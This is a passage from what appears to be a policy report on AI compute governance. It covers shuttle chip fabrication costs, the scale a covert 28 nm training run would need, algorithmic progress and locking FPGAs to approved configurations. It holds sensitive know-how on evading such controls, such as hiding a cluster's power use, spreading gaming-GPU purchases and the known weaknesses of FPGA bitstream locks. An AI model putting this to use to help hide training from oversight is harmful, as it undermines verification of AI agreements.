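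Before starting the layout, the customer signs a confidentiality agreement and receives the process design kit. According to Muse Semiconductor, the broker can usually also supply the foundry's standard cells and memory generators, in most cases for free. A designer who uses one of the open kits doesn't need to sign a confidentiality agreement to get it, and can finish the layout before any broker or foundry knows about it.

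The signed purchase order was due by March 6, a trial version of the layout by April 8 and the final version by May 3. Software checks the layout file against the foundry's rules, such as the minimum wire width and spacing. From this check the broker learns whether the fab can print the layout, but not what the chip is for, although the file contains every circuit on the chip.

Two optional steps reveal more about the chip. A customer can ask for a check that the layout matches the intended circuit, but this requires the netlist, which is much easier to interpret than the layout. Customers can also use blocks licensed from other companies, but they often receive only outlines of them. The suppliers send the actual contents to TSMC, which inserts them into the layout, so TSMC learns which blocks the chip contains. A fast memory interface and several chip-to-chip links would strongly suggest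 that the customer was building an accelerator.

Tapeout was on May 5, and Europractice expected to ship the chips on July 26. Shuttle customers commonly receive bare dies, which they can't solder directly to a board. A packaging company attaches the connections. To do this, it needs the die's dimensions and a plan of its contacts, but not the circuit design.

### Prices and waiting times in 2026

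The table lists the smallest standard order on one or two shuttles at each node. Prices and chip counts come from Europractice's 2026 list and from *GF180MCU Run 3* by wafer.space, a shuttle company for GlobalFoundries' 180 nm process.

| Node and foundry | Minimum order | Price | Chips | Tapeout to shipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm, X-FAB | 2.3 mm² | €5,700 | 50 | 23 weeks |
| 180 nm, GlobalFoundries through wafer.space | 4.9 mm² | $3,000 | 1,000 | About 6 months on the first run |
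| 130 nm, IHP | 0.8 mm² | €3,600 | 40 | About 6 months |
| 65 nm, TSMC | 1 mm² | €4,491 | Under 200 | 10 weeks |
| 28 nm, TSMC | 1 mm² | €10,609 | Under 200 | 12 weeks |
| 16 nm, TSMC | 1 mm² | €30,592 | Under 200 | 13 weeks |

For TSMC, the last two columns are based on the regular shuttle schedule, whose shipping dates apply to orders of fewer than 200 dies. Larger orders can take one to three weeks longer. Europractice warns that several TSMC shuttles are "extremely loaded" and that latecomers may go on a waiting list. It also offers places on TSMC's 7 nm shuttles.

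The wait depends more on the foundry than on the node. Europractice's *X-FAB Run Schedule 2026* (2025) allows 30 weeks for a second 180 nm process, more than twice as long as TSMC needs at 16 nm.

Minimum orders at 28 nm cover very little silicon. The C906, a small open processor core, would almost fill the square millimeter even without connections to the outside. CMC's *DMT_Fab* lists 100 bare dies of a 16-square-millimeter chip on GlobalFoundries' 28 nm process at $193,004, or $1,930 each. Prices at this node were similar in about 2018, when Muse charged $14,000 per square millimeter, according to slides hosted by UC Davis.

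Universities and research institutes often pay less, but the largest discount is for designers who are willing to publish, so someone who wants to keep a design secret can't get it. IHP normally charges companies €4,500 per square millimeter for its basic 130 nm process. It charges €1,500 on its open-source runs, or €1,000 if the participants together fill more than 150 square millimeters. The basic offer on these runs is 20 bare dies, according to *Low Cost Open Source MPW Access with IHP 130nm BiCMOS OpenPDK* (Grabinski, 2025).

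Some programs select their participants. NW AI Hub (2026), an American research consortium, opened applications in March for a 28 nm shuttle that it considers ideal for AI accelerators and custom processors.

Foundries can also withdraw an old process for purely commercial reasons. In June 2026, IMEC relayed the news that TSMC would accept no new or revised designs at 90 or 130 nm from October 1, but would continue to produce existing ones. OMEGA had built its plans around the 130 nm process. It estimated that moving to TSMC's 65 nm process would delay its chips by about 12 months, and moving to a 110 nm process at UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, by about 18 months. Vanguard, a TSMC affiliate, may take over the 130 nm line, but OMEGA could find no schedule for the transfer.

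### Hobbyists and startups after Efabless

Until 2021, almost nobody outside a company or university could get a chip made. That year Google began paying for shuttles on SkyWater's 130 nm process, which were free to anyone who published their design. Efabless, an American startup, organized them. It also launched a paid service, chipIgnite, which started at $9,750 for 100 packaged chips, according to Business Wire.

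Tiny Tapeout, run by the engineer Matt Venn, lowered the price further by dividing one shuttle place among hundreds of people. Each person buys one or more small tiles on a shared chip, and a selector circuit connects one design at a time to the chip's pins. Every participant can receive a copy of the chip, which contains everyone's designs.

Efabless closed without warning in March 2025. A funding round had fallen through, according to Tiny Tapeout (2025). Less than a month before closing, the company had promised "a bright future" and said its work included 80 commercial designs, as *Open Source Silicon Project Tiny Tapeout Hits Trouble* reported. The closure disrupted three of Tiny Tapeout's shuttles. The chips from the first were awaiting packaging, and 200 of them eventually arrived. The second was still in the fab and was probably never finished, and the third never began.

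Most participants had submitted RTL, so Tiny Tapeout could generate new layouts for a different foundry. By April it had sent most of the digital designs to IHP. OMEGA's chips are harder to move because they contain analog circuits. An open processor core would likewise be easier to move to another foundry than an accelerator with a fast memory interface, which needs analog circuits.

Because the German government had paid for the IHP run, Tiny Tapeout could only lend the chips, for up to two years, and only to people in the European Union or Switzerland. Unrestricted access returned that autumn through two new companies.

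Two former Efabless executives, Jeff DiCorpo and Mohamed Kassem, founded ChipFoundry to restart the SkyWater shuttles. According to Tiny Tapeout, if customers fill less than half the places on a run, ChipFoundry postpones their designs to the next one. Tim Ansell, who had started the free shuttles at Google, founded wafer.space in Singapore. Its first run closed in November 2025 with every place taken, and it was shipping chips by the time orders for the second run closed on June 30, 2026. It has since announced a third run, which adds the $3,000 minimum order. Cadence also sells places on SkyWater's process but delivers only 40 unpackaged dies per place.

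In mid-November 2026, Tiny Tapeout had three shuttles open at once, two on SkyWater's process and one on GlobalFoundries'. On a run in September 2025, it charged €50 for a tile, €100 for a chip on a development board and €25 for shipping. Access for hobbyists is therefore at least as good as before Efabless closed, though most of it now depends on two foundries and a few very small companies.

These companies also act as intermediaries between the designer and the foundry. Tiny Tapeout's *TTSKY25b submitted* describes a single chip with 316 designs on it, including a RISC-V processor that can run a small version of Linux. SkyWater received that chip through ChipFoundry as one layout, and would have to ask ChipFoundry and Tiny Tapeout who had designed which part. Tiny Tapeout publishes a map of the designs on each chip, so this one is easy to inspect. wafer.space lets customers keep their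 designs private, but each layout must pass wafer.space's automated checks before it goes to GlobalFoundries.

Making chips without a foundry is not yet realistic. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made chips with 100 transistors and 10-micrometer features in his family's garage. The best university laboratories have done better. In 2019 MIT researchers built a simple 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 carbon-nanotube transistors with micrometer-scale features.

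### The cost of one processor in different quantities

KianV, a 32-bit RISC-V processor that can run Linux, was among the designs on wafer.space's first run. It includes a controller for external memory, so it comes close to what someone would need for ordinary private computing. A full slot on the run measures 3.93 by 5.12 millimeters, about 20 square millimeters. The table compares three ways to order a 180 nm chip of that size, without packaging or testing.

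| Order | Chips | Total | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-FAB shuttle through Europractice | 50 | €27,594 | €552 |
| wafer.space, one full place | 1,000 | $8,000 | $8 |
| Dedicated mask set | 10,000 | $111,320 | $11.13 |

The X-FAB price is €1,314 per square millimeter for the version with six metal layers, and Europractice rounds the area up to 21 square millimeters. The dedicated mask set costs $105,000 at Khazraee and colleagues' prices. A 200-millimeter wafer has room for about 1,400 chips, so eight wafers, at a total of $6,320, would provide 10,000 chips with a margin for faulty ones.

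At 10,000 chips, wafer.space would still be cheaper than a dedicated mask set. Ten places would cost $80,000, if one run had that many free. The dedicated set becomes cheaper at about 14,000 chips, or at about 8,000 if the masks cost only $60,000. Beyond that point the savings grow quickly, because each extra chip costs less than a dollar. At 100,000 chips, the average cost would be under $2 per chip.

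wafer.space is unusual in delivering so many chips. Tiny Tapeout's *Wafer.space* puts the number at about ten times what it gets from SkyWater or IHP. On most shuttles a customer who wants more soon reaches a limit. X-FAB's includes 50 dies and sells at most 50 more, at €25 each, and not on every run. Each extra wafer also carries all the other customers' designs, which nobody may want. Sharing can go further if enough customers need large numbers at the same time. Efabless offered up to 100,000 chips from shared masks and required a dedicated set only for orders of a million or more.

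The difference in cost between a trial batch and a useful quantity is much larger on newer nodes. A 2-square-millimeter chip on TSMC's 28 nm shuttle costs €19,801 for 100 chips, or about €200 each. Dedicated masks would add $225 per chip even in a batch of 10,000. The cost per chip is about the same, but the customer needs more than $2 million instead of about €20,000. A company could raise that much, but a group of hobbyists probably could not.

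Sharing a production run saves the least money on large chips such as AI accelerators. A 16 nm chip with 25 copies of the largest configuration from Voyager, Stanford's open accelerator generator, might take up 240 square millimeters, including memory interfaces and other supporting circuits. At the rate for TSMC's small-area shuttle, the order would cost about €6.8 million, if the organizer accepted a chip that large. A dedicated mask set costs $5.7 million, and the customer could then buy as many wafers as the foundry would sell, at about $11,000 each.

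## How much AI computing older manufacturing could supply

A company with enough money, or a state with its own fab, can order far more than a small batch of chips. A large 28 nm fab could use a week or two of its normal output to make the processors for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, about what Patel and Singh estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. Powering the chips, supplying them with memory and making them work together would be much harder. Running an existing model takes far less computing than training one, and 28 nm chips can do it well.

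### What older nodes lose

A chip made on an older node has fewer transistors per square millimeter, so it has room for fewer arithmetic units. Each operation also takes more energy, because larger transistors and longer wires hold more charge and usually run at a higher voltage.

Published estimates of how much density older processes lose differ widely. In *Scaling equations for the accurate prediction of CMOS device performance*, Stillmaker and Baas (2017) used simulated circuits and industry forecasts to derive factors that imply a circuit shrinks 110-fold between 130 nm and 7 nm. In *DeepScaleTool*, Sarangi and Baas (2021) fitted curves to Intel's published data on its own processes and got a factor of 755. Finished products are closer to the lower figure, partly because whole chips include memories and interfaces, which shrink less than logic. The number of transistors per square millimeter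 rose about 85-fold from Nvidia's GeForce 6800 Ultra (130 nm) to its A100 (7 nm).

The next table therefore uses real Nvidia GPUs and compares each with the H100, a data-center chip from 2022.

| Node | GPU | Million transistors per mm² | Density loss | Energy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nm | H100 | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 nm, a refined 16 nm process | V100 | 26 | 3.8 times | About 2 times |
| 28 nm | M40 | 13 | 7.4 times | About 6 times |
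| 65 nm | GeForce GTX 280 | 2.4 | 40 times | 15 to 20 times |
| 130 nm | GeForce 6800 Ultra | 0.8 | About 130 times | 35 to 50 times |

The energy column is rough. For the V100 and M40, it compares the chips by power limit divided by transistor count and clock speed. The two oldest rows extend that series with Sarangi and Baas's fourfold energy saving between 130 nm and 45 nm, and Khazraee and colleagues' estimate of a nearly sixfold saving between 130 nm and 40 nm. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) supports the general pattern. It found that power per square millimeter stayed within a fairly narrow range on most nodes, so energy per transistor must have fallen about as fast as density rose. Some accelerators, including Amazon's Trainium3, have since moved to 3 nm, which widens every gap in the table.

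A designer can't make up for low transistor density with a much bigger chip. Lithography machines expose at most about 858 square millimeters at a time, and the H100 already takes up 814. A designer working at 28 nm has to use more chips instead and connect them.

Design matters as much as the node, as these accelerators show:

| Chip | Node | Die area, mm² | Peak rate, trillion operations per second | TPP | Power, watts | Watts per trillion operations per second |
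|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU | 28 nm | Up to 331 | 92 (8-bit) | 736 | 75 | 0.8 |
| Nvidia M40 | 28 nm | 601 | 7 (32-bit) | 224 | 250 | 36 |
| Nvidia V100 | 12 nm | 815 | 125 (16-bit) | 2,000 | 300 | 2.4 |
| Nvidia H100 | 4 nm | 814 | 989 (16-bit) | 15,800 | 700 | 0.7 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4 nm | About 1,600, in two dies | 2,250 (16-bit) | 36,000 | 1,000 | 0.4 |

The M40 needs about 50 times as much power as the H100 for the same rate of arithmetic. Its older manufacturing node explains only about a factor of six, and the rest comes mainly from design. The M40 has no dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices, and it uses 32-bit numbers while the H100 uses 16-bit ones. Google's TPU, made on the same node as the M40, is far more efficient because it does little except multiply 8-bit integers, which are usually too imprecise for training.

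### A training run on 28 nm chips

The number of chips a training run needs follows from its size, its length and how well it uses the hardware:

chips = total operations ÷ (seconds × utilization × peak operations per second per chip)

Performing 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, would take about 459,000 M40-class chips if each achieved 40% of its peak rate of 7 × 10¹² operations per second (10²⁵ ÷ (7,776,000 × 0.4 × 7 × 10¹²)). At 250 watts each, the chips would draw about 115 megawatts.

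A 300-millimeter wafer fits about 90 dies the size of the M40's. At a 70% yield, 63 of them work and the run needs about 7,300 wafers. That yield implies roughly 0.06 defects per square centimeter, which is plausible for a process refined for more than a decade. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, only about 50 dies per wafer would work, and the run would need about 9,200 wafers. The assumed utilization is realistic for modern hardware, since Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on H100s, but it is optimistic for hundreds of thousands of old chips.

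Google's TPU, with 16-bit multipliers in place of its 8-bit ones, is a better starting point than the M40 for a 28 nm training chip designed today. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so about a quarter as many would fit, giving 23 trillion operations per second. Training also needs faster memory and links between chips. To allow for these, the design in the table below draws twice as much power as the TPU and has a die as large as the M40's.

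| | M40-class, 28 nm | Purpose-built, 28 nm | V100, 12 nm | H100, 4 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 459,000 | 140,000 | 25,700 | 3,250 |
| Power, chips alone | 115 MW | 21 MW | 7.7 MW | 2.3 MW |
| Wafers, at the same defect rate | 7,300 | 2,200 | 660 | 80 |

The estimate of 21 megawatts seems about right, if slightly optimistic, when compared with two other chips. The 28 nm deep-learning server that Khazraee and colleagues modeled would draw 24 megawatts at the same total rate, though that figure covers more than the chips. Google's second TPU, a training chip made on a 16 nm process, would draw about 20 megawatts. A 28 nm chip would probably need a better design to match it.

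A careful design therefore cuts the power needed by a factor of about five, but it still needs about nine times as much as H100s would. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, every figure in the table grows tenfold, so the run would take 1.4 million purpose-built chips drawing 210 megawatts.

### What runs short before wafers

Wafers are the easiest part to get. A large 28 nm fab can process about 40,000 a month, so 7,300 would use less than a week of its capacity. At the $7,600 per wafer that Khazraee and colleagues reported, the wafers would cost about $55 million and the masks another $2.25 million.

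Electricity is a more serious limit. Over 90 days, the M40-class chips alone would use about 250 gigawatt-hours. If cooling, host computers and network equipment added another 50%, the site would draw more than 170 megawatts. A state could supply that much power but would have trouble hiding it. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for new, unexplained buildings in satellite images and to watch existing industrial sites that could become data centers. With the same overhead, the purpose-built chips would need perhaps 30 megawatts, which could plausibly pass for a large factory's power use.

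Memory has to come from elsewhere, because a fab that makes logic chips can't easily switch to DRAM, the standard type of main memory. At 12 gigabytes each, 459,000 M40s would need 5.5 million gigabytes, 21 times as much as the H100s. Three companies make most of the world's DRAM, and they would notice an order of this size. A designer could use high-bandwidth memory instead, but it is in short supply, and Patel and Singh cite a forecast that the shortage will last until at least the end of 2027.

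Each processor must then be packaged and mounted on a circuit board with its memory and power supply. At eight per server, the M40-class chips would fill more than 57,000 servers. Packaging and assembly companies would therefore handle far more of this project than the fab would, unless the state did the work itself.

The network is the hardest part to build. By a common rule of thumb, a training run of 10²⁵ operations suits a model with about 290 billion weights. Each weight takes up about 16 bytes during training because the chips also store the corrections to it. One copy of the model would fill the memory of at least 385 M40s, compared with 58 H100s. The cluster would hold about 1,200 copies, each training on different text.

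Engineers could split each copy of the model into a pipeline of 48 groups of eight chips, with each group passing its results to the next. The chips at the end sit idle until the first results reach them. If all the copies together process 16 million tokens before each update of the weights, each copy receives only about three passages of 4,096 tokens. In a simple pipeline, each group would then be busy 3 ÷ (3 + 48 − 1), or 6%, of the time. Cutting the passages into smaller pieces would keep the chips busier but require many more messages. Chips with more memory would allow a shorter pipeline.

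Breakdowns also become more frequent. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 459,000 chips would have one about every seven minutes, and the purpose-built alternative, with 140,000 chips, would have one every 22 minutes. The operators would need spare machines and software that isolates a fault without stopping the whole run.

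The run would still be possible for a determined state, but the state would have to build one of the largest computing clusters in the world, with its own chips, boards and software, to do what 3,250 H100s can do in one modest data center.

### Ordinary computing and running existing models

Older manufacturing is more than enough for ordinary private computing. One 28 nm wafer has room for about 6,800 chips of 10 square millimeters each, and a chip that size can hold a small processor with its memory interface. A few dozen wafers could supply a small city with basic computers.

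Running an existing model also suits older nodes, because memory speed limits how fast a chip can generate text for one user. The M40's memory delivers 288 gigabytes per second, so with a 4-gigabyte model it can generate at most 72 tokens per second, which is much faster than people read. With the same model, the limit is 115 tokens per second for a 16 nm FPGA board with high-bandwidth memory and about 8 for the first TPU, whose memory delivers 34 gigabytes per second.

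The energy penalty of an older node also matters less here. According to Patel and Singh's figures for a process of about 45 nm, fetching 64 bits from external memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation takes a few. Reading 4 gigabytes for one token would therefore use 0.65 to 1.3 joules. The 16 billion operations needed for that token would use about 0.05 joules, at 3 picojoules each. Even if a newer node almost eliminated the energy used for arithmetic, the total would hardly change.

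Ando, Eto and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Kernel Mapping and Comprehensive System Evaluation of LLM Acceleration*, projected how a 28 nm version of their accelerator, IMAX, would run language models. IMAX is a row of simple processing elements with small memories between them. They designed it for many kinds of calculation, so it has no circuits specific to AI models. They ran it on an FPGA at 145 MHz and used commercial design software to estimate that a TSMC 28 nm version would reach 840 MHz. That chip would take up 14.6 square millimeters, and each processing lane would draw 2.2 to 6.1 watts, depending on the number format.

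On a representative task, the projected IMAX chip took 5.63 seconds, compared with about 0.8 seconds for Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming GPU made on a 5 nm-class process. IMAX used less energy than the GPU on many of the smaller tasks. For example, it used 15.5 joules, compared with the GPU's 28.4, to run a model of 1.7 billion weights on a short question with a four-token answer. In the heaviest case, a model of 8 billion weights at 8 bits, IMAX used more energy, at 1,149 joules compared with 548.

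The energy comparison is biased toward IMAX because Ando and colleagues assumed that each GPU always drew its maximum rated power. They also did not manufacture the chip. The accelerator performed poorly with the 8-billion-weight model because it spent much of its time waiting for data from a slow host computer. With the 1.7-billion-weight model, it took 14.7 seconds to process 32 input tokens and generate 16. A 28 nm chip with the M40's memory system would avoid most of the wait for data.

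### Chinese 14 nm and 7 nm production

China's largest foundry, SMIC, has newer fabs that make 14 nm and 7 nm chips, although US export controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines. Its 7 nm chips include Huawei's Ascend accelerators. The Ascend 910C combines two of these chips in one package and reaches about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second. About 4,100 910Cs could complete the training run in 90 days.

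In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make around 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026 and as many as 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range. Even half that many 910Cs could carry out more than 70 such runs at once, so China doesn't need 28 nm chips to train models of this size. An American mandate for on-chip controls would not cover these accelerators unless Beijing agreed to similar controls. Memory may limit production more than the logic dies do, and Huawei has announced its own high-bandwidth memory for the Ascend chips scheduled for 2026.

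Some Chinese engineers hope to get similar performance from 14 nm. In November 2025, Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University, proposed bonding 18 nm DRAM on top of a 14 nm logic chip. Thousands of short vertical connections would replace the wires that normally run to separate memory chips, so moving data would take less time and energy. Wei claimed the design would reach 120 trillion operations per second, at 2 trillion per watt. At those figures, about 27,000 chips drawing 1.6 megawatts could complete the run, making them more efficient than H100s.

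That is hard to accept without measurements from a working chip. The V100, made on a comparable node, performs about 0.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt. Stacked memory would save much of the energy used to move data but none of the energy used for multiplication, and DRAM works poorly on top of a hot processor. The proposal is more convincing for generating text, where bandwidth matters most, than for training.

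### Existing chips outside the controls

Anyone who could get existing accelerators would have little reason to make 28 nm ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that much of the world's AI computing lies outside the leading developers. The 3,250 H100s in the example are less than 0.1% of 4 million. If a mandate applied only to new chips, a tiny share of existing chips would be enough for the run.

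Some of the older chips also fall outside the export definition that the Chip Security Act borrows. The V100, for example, has a TPP of 2,000 and a performance density of about 2.5, which put it below the thresholds. Yet 25,700 V100s, drawing 7.7 megawatts, could do the job.

Aarne and Petrie want a census of existing chips, based on manufacturers' records and any government registries. They think it could cover most data-center accelerators, since a few multinational companies own them. Inspectors could then make random visits to check that owners still had their chips and had not gathered them into an undeclared cluster. Some owners might return their chips for a retrofit. They would set a low threshold for registration, because adding a chip to a list takes little effort and makes stricter oversight possible later. Aarne and Petrie concede that governments could pressure companies to falsify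 the records.

They would probably exempt gaming GPUs, even though the best ones are not dramatically weaker than data-center chips. They think a buyer who collected enough of them to matter would be conspicuous, and that states and large companies would risk detection during inspections. The training run would take about 19,500 RTX 4090s, each performing 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A single purchase of that size would be noticeable, though a patient buyer could spread it over many shops and countries. The cards also lack the fast links that data-center GPUs use to work together.

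### Whether the remaining computing matters

Aarne and Petrie are willing to let some computing escape the controls because better algorithms help everyone, so whoever has the most computing stays ahead. Developers under the controls could use their stronger models to build defenses against whatever a weaker, ungoverned model could do. On this view, governments only need to control the most advanced AI at any given time, rather than keep everyone else below a fixed level of ability forever.

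Critics reply that some abilities might be dangerous at a fixed level, however capable the leading models are by then. If a model could help someone design a biological weapon, for example, a better model elsewhere would help only if it produced a defense in time. Each level of ability also becomes cheaper to reach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same ability to about a third. It therefore concludes that monitoring must either cover a large amount of computing from the start or expand over time.

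*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) gives a higher estimate of the algorithmic gain. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure of ability, uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much ability rises with training computation, and then compares models from different years. It estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. For only the models with the most efficient algorithms, the central estimate was ninefold.

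Three years at six times a year reduces the requirement by 6 × 6 × 6, or 216. In the example, this would happen as follows:

| Yearly gain | Operations needed after three years | M40-class chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | 459,000 | 115 MW |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²³ | 17,000 | 4.3 MW |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²² | 2,100 | 0.5 MW |
| 9 times | 1.4 × 10²² | 630 | 0.16 MW |

At sixfold a year, a medium-sized company could in three years attempt a project that only a state could attempt now. The 2,100 chips would come from 34 wafers, and the building would need about as much power as a large supermarket.

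Recent disclosures from Anthropic have strengthened the critics' case. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators lower their threshold for large developers' models from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations.

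backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the news very bad for agreements that depend on verifying computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, would make new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter concluded that covert projects are easier than Plan A's designers assumed, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

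Vladimir Nesov replied that the consequences depend on how much computing the dangerous abilities require. "Most" Claude models need not include the strongest, and Nesov guesses that one of the strongest, Claude Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If new methods have since tripled efficiency, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations. At 28 nm, that would require the 1.4 million purpose-built chips and 210 megawatts calculated earlier, which is a very large project to hide.

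The sixfold trend may also not hold for small clusters. Ho and colleagues assume that algorithms improve at the same rate at every scale of training, but acknowledge that they lacked the data to test this. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence against this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from a small model one after another, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations from published research added less than another factor of ten.

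Most of the remaining gain came from changes that help more as training runs grow. The largest was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the transformers that language models use today. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* summarizes measurements in which the transformer needed about 6 times less computing than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times less at 10¹⁷. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favored developers with more computing, which supports Aarne and Petrie's argument.

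This matters for the example because the training run gets smaller as algorithms improve. A method that saves a great deal at 10²⁵ operations may save less at 5 × 10²², so the real reduction after three years could be well below 216-fold, though how far below is unknown. The largest model in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments had 29 million weights, and they extrapolated from there. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the effect is probably small when companies measure progress every few months, at close to their current scale. The example differs because it applies three years of gains to an ever smaller run.

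Old chips would also miss some of the savings that newer ones get. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the network. This reduces the arithmetic, but Patel and Singh point out that every part must still stay in memory and that sending tokens to the right parts adds communication. A cluster of 28 nm chips has little memory or communication capacity to spare. Training with 8-bit or smaller numbers saves little on a chip like the M40, which has no circuits designed for them. Leading developers also don't publish all of their methods, so a covert project might have to rediscover some of them with fewer machines for experiments.

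However, a covert project might not have to train a model from scratch. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same result in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Kaplan presented these results as evidence of how much later training can add. A project with a few thousand older chips could start from a model with public weights and do only the later training. Aarne and Petrie expect controls to keep the weights of powerful models from such projects, which works only if developers neither publish the weights nor let anyone steal them.

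If the sixfold trend holds at smaller scales, older fabs gain little importance, because other sources of ungoverned computing become sufficient at the same time. After three years, the run would need about 15 H100s or 90 gaming cards. Making chips at 28 nm would still be worthwhile mainly for a state that had no access to newer chips, or that needed far more computing than it could collect without attracting attention.

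## Locking FPGAs to approved configurations

Many FPGAs can already reject any bitstream that lacks the right key or signature. Owners use this feature to keep other people from copying or altering their designs. A government could require manufacturers to use it to restrict owners instead, so that new FPGAs would load only designs that the manufacturer or a regulator had approved. The lock would need little new circuitry. But researchers have repeatedly broken the existing protections, and an owner trying to break the lock would have physical access to the chip and as much time as needed.

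### What encryption, authentication and fuses protect

Most large FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off. Each time the chip starts, it reads the bitstream from a separate memory chip or receives it from a computer. On an unprotected board, anyone who can read that memory can copy the design, and write access is enough to replace it with another.

Encryption keeps the design secret. The design software encrypts the bitstream, and a fixed circuit in the FPGA decrypts it with a key stored on the chip. According to a Xilinx guide (2023), UltraScale and UltraScale+ FPGAs can store this key either in battery-backed memory, where the owner can erase or replace it, or in eFUSEs, tiny links that a strong current changes permanently. The chip has no path for reading the key back from either.

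Encryption doesn't necessarily stop someone from loading a different design. Efinix's *Verifying Security Settings* warns that the company's Titanium FPGAs still accept unencrypted bitstreams after the owner has fused an encryption key. The FPGAs restrict which bitstreams they accept only if the owner sets the fuses for authentication, which checks that the bitstream comes from a keyholder and that nobody has changed it.

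An FPGA can authenticate a bitstream using a shared secret or a signature. According to AMD's *Bootgen User Guide* (2022), AMD's 7-series chips use a shared secret, as do UltraScale chips unless the owner chooses otherwise. The key that checks a bitstream can also produce a valid one, so anyone who extracts it from the chip can forge approvals. With a signature, the designer signs the bitstream with a private key that never enters the FPGA. The chip holds only a hash, or short fingerprint, of the matching public key, so someone who read out every bit on the chip still couldn't sign a bitstream.

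A lock against owners should therefore use signatures. UltraScale chips support RSA-2048 signatures, but designs can take up to three times as long to load with them. With signatures on, owners also can't use partial reconfiguration, which replaces part of a design while the rest keeps running, or load the design over PCIe, the usual connection between a card and its host computer. A mandate that relied on these signatures would take useful features away from data centers.

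### Handing the keys to a regulator

At present, the owner normally holds the keys. *Authentication*, a document from Altera's former parent company Intel, explains that in Altera's newer FPGAs, the fused key identifies the device owner and permanently turns on authentication. Under a mandate, the factory would fuse a regulator's or manufacturer's key before selling the chip. The same circuit would then stop the owner from loading any configuration that the keyholder hadn't approved.

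Altera already has some of the control needed to lock its FPGAs to approved configurations. Intel's *Hardware Root of Trust* describes a small processor in each of these chips, the Secure Device Manager, that controls configuration and runs firmware signed by Altera. Altera can update the firmware in response to new threats, and could presumably write a version that requires a regulator's approval. That would work best on new chips. The design software packs the firmware into each bitstream, so an older chip would keep accepting older firmware unless the chip had some way to revoke that firmware.

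A regulator wouldn't have to sign every bitstream itself. Intel's (2023) security guide for Altera's Stratix 10 describes using a root key to authorize several signing keys, each with its own permissions and a cancellation number. Holders of those keys can then sign bitstreams. The regulator could keep the root key offline and give signing keys to manufacturers or universities. Intel recommends storing keys in a hardware security module, a device that holds keys and signs with them. Even so, a thief or corrupt employee with access to a signing key could approve any design until the regulator canceled the key.

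Canceling keys is awkward because fuses are limited and permanent. Xilinx's *Zynq Ultrascale+ MPSoC Security Features* notes that these chips hold two primary public keys, so the owner can effectively revoke only one. Secondary keys allow more revocations. On Altera's Agilex chips, the owner can cancel a root key only while another remains valid, according to Intel (2022). A cancellation must also reach the chip. An FPGA in an offline machine would keep accepting the canceled key, and its owner might not want to deliver the update. Expiring approvals would solve this, but the chip would need a trustworthy clock or counter and regular contact with the regulator.

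The signature method could become obsolete, and the regulator could not replace a broken method that is built into a chip's fixed circuits. Electronic Design's *Secure Control FPGA Packs Post-Quantum Protections* describes a Lattice chip that supports signatures designed to withstand quantum computers, while earlier FPGAs have mostly been limited to RSA and elliptic curves.

Approving designs would probably take the most work. Authentication covers the whole bitstream, so changing one bit invalidates the signature. Developers may rebuild a design many times a day, and each build would need a new signature. Nobody could inspect all these files by hand, so software would have to determine what each one computes. *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration* (2026) proposes a circuit that would help screen bitstreams within milliseconds as they load, though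 it is meant to catch malicious designs rather than unlicensed AI accelerators.

### FPGAs already sold

A government could lock some FPGAs after they are sold. AMD warned customers in its *Design Advisory for Versal ACAP, Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC/RFSoC and UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Devices* (2022) that attackers could take over security features the owner had left unused, then load their own code or keep the owner from loading legitimate designs. AMD compared this to ransomware. A government could use the same features openly, but someone would have to find each board and either visit it or persuade the owner to cooperate. If the owner had already fused their own key into the chip, the government might have to replace the chip.

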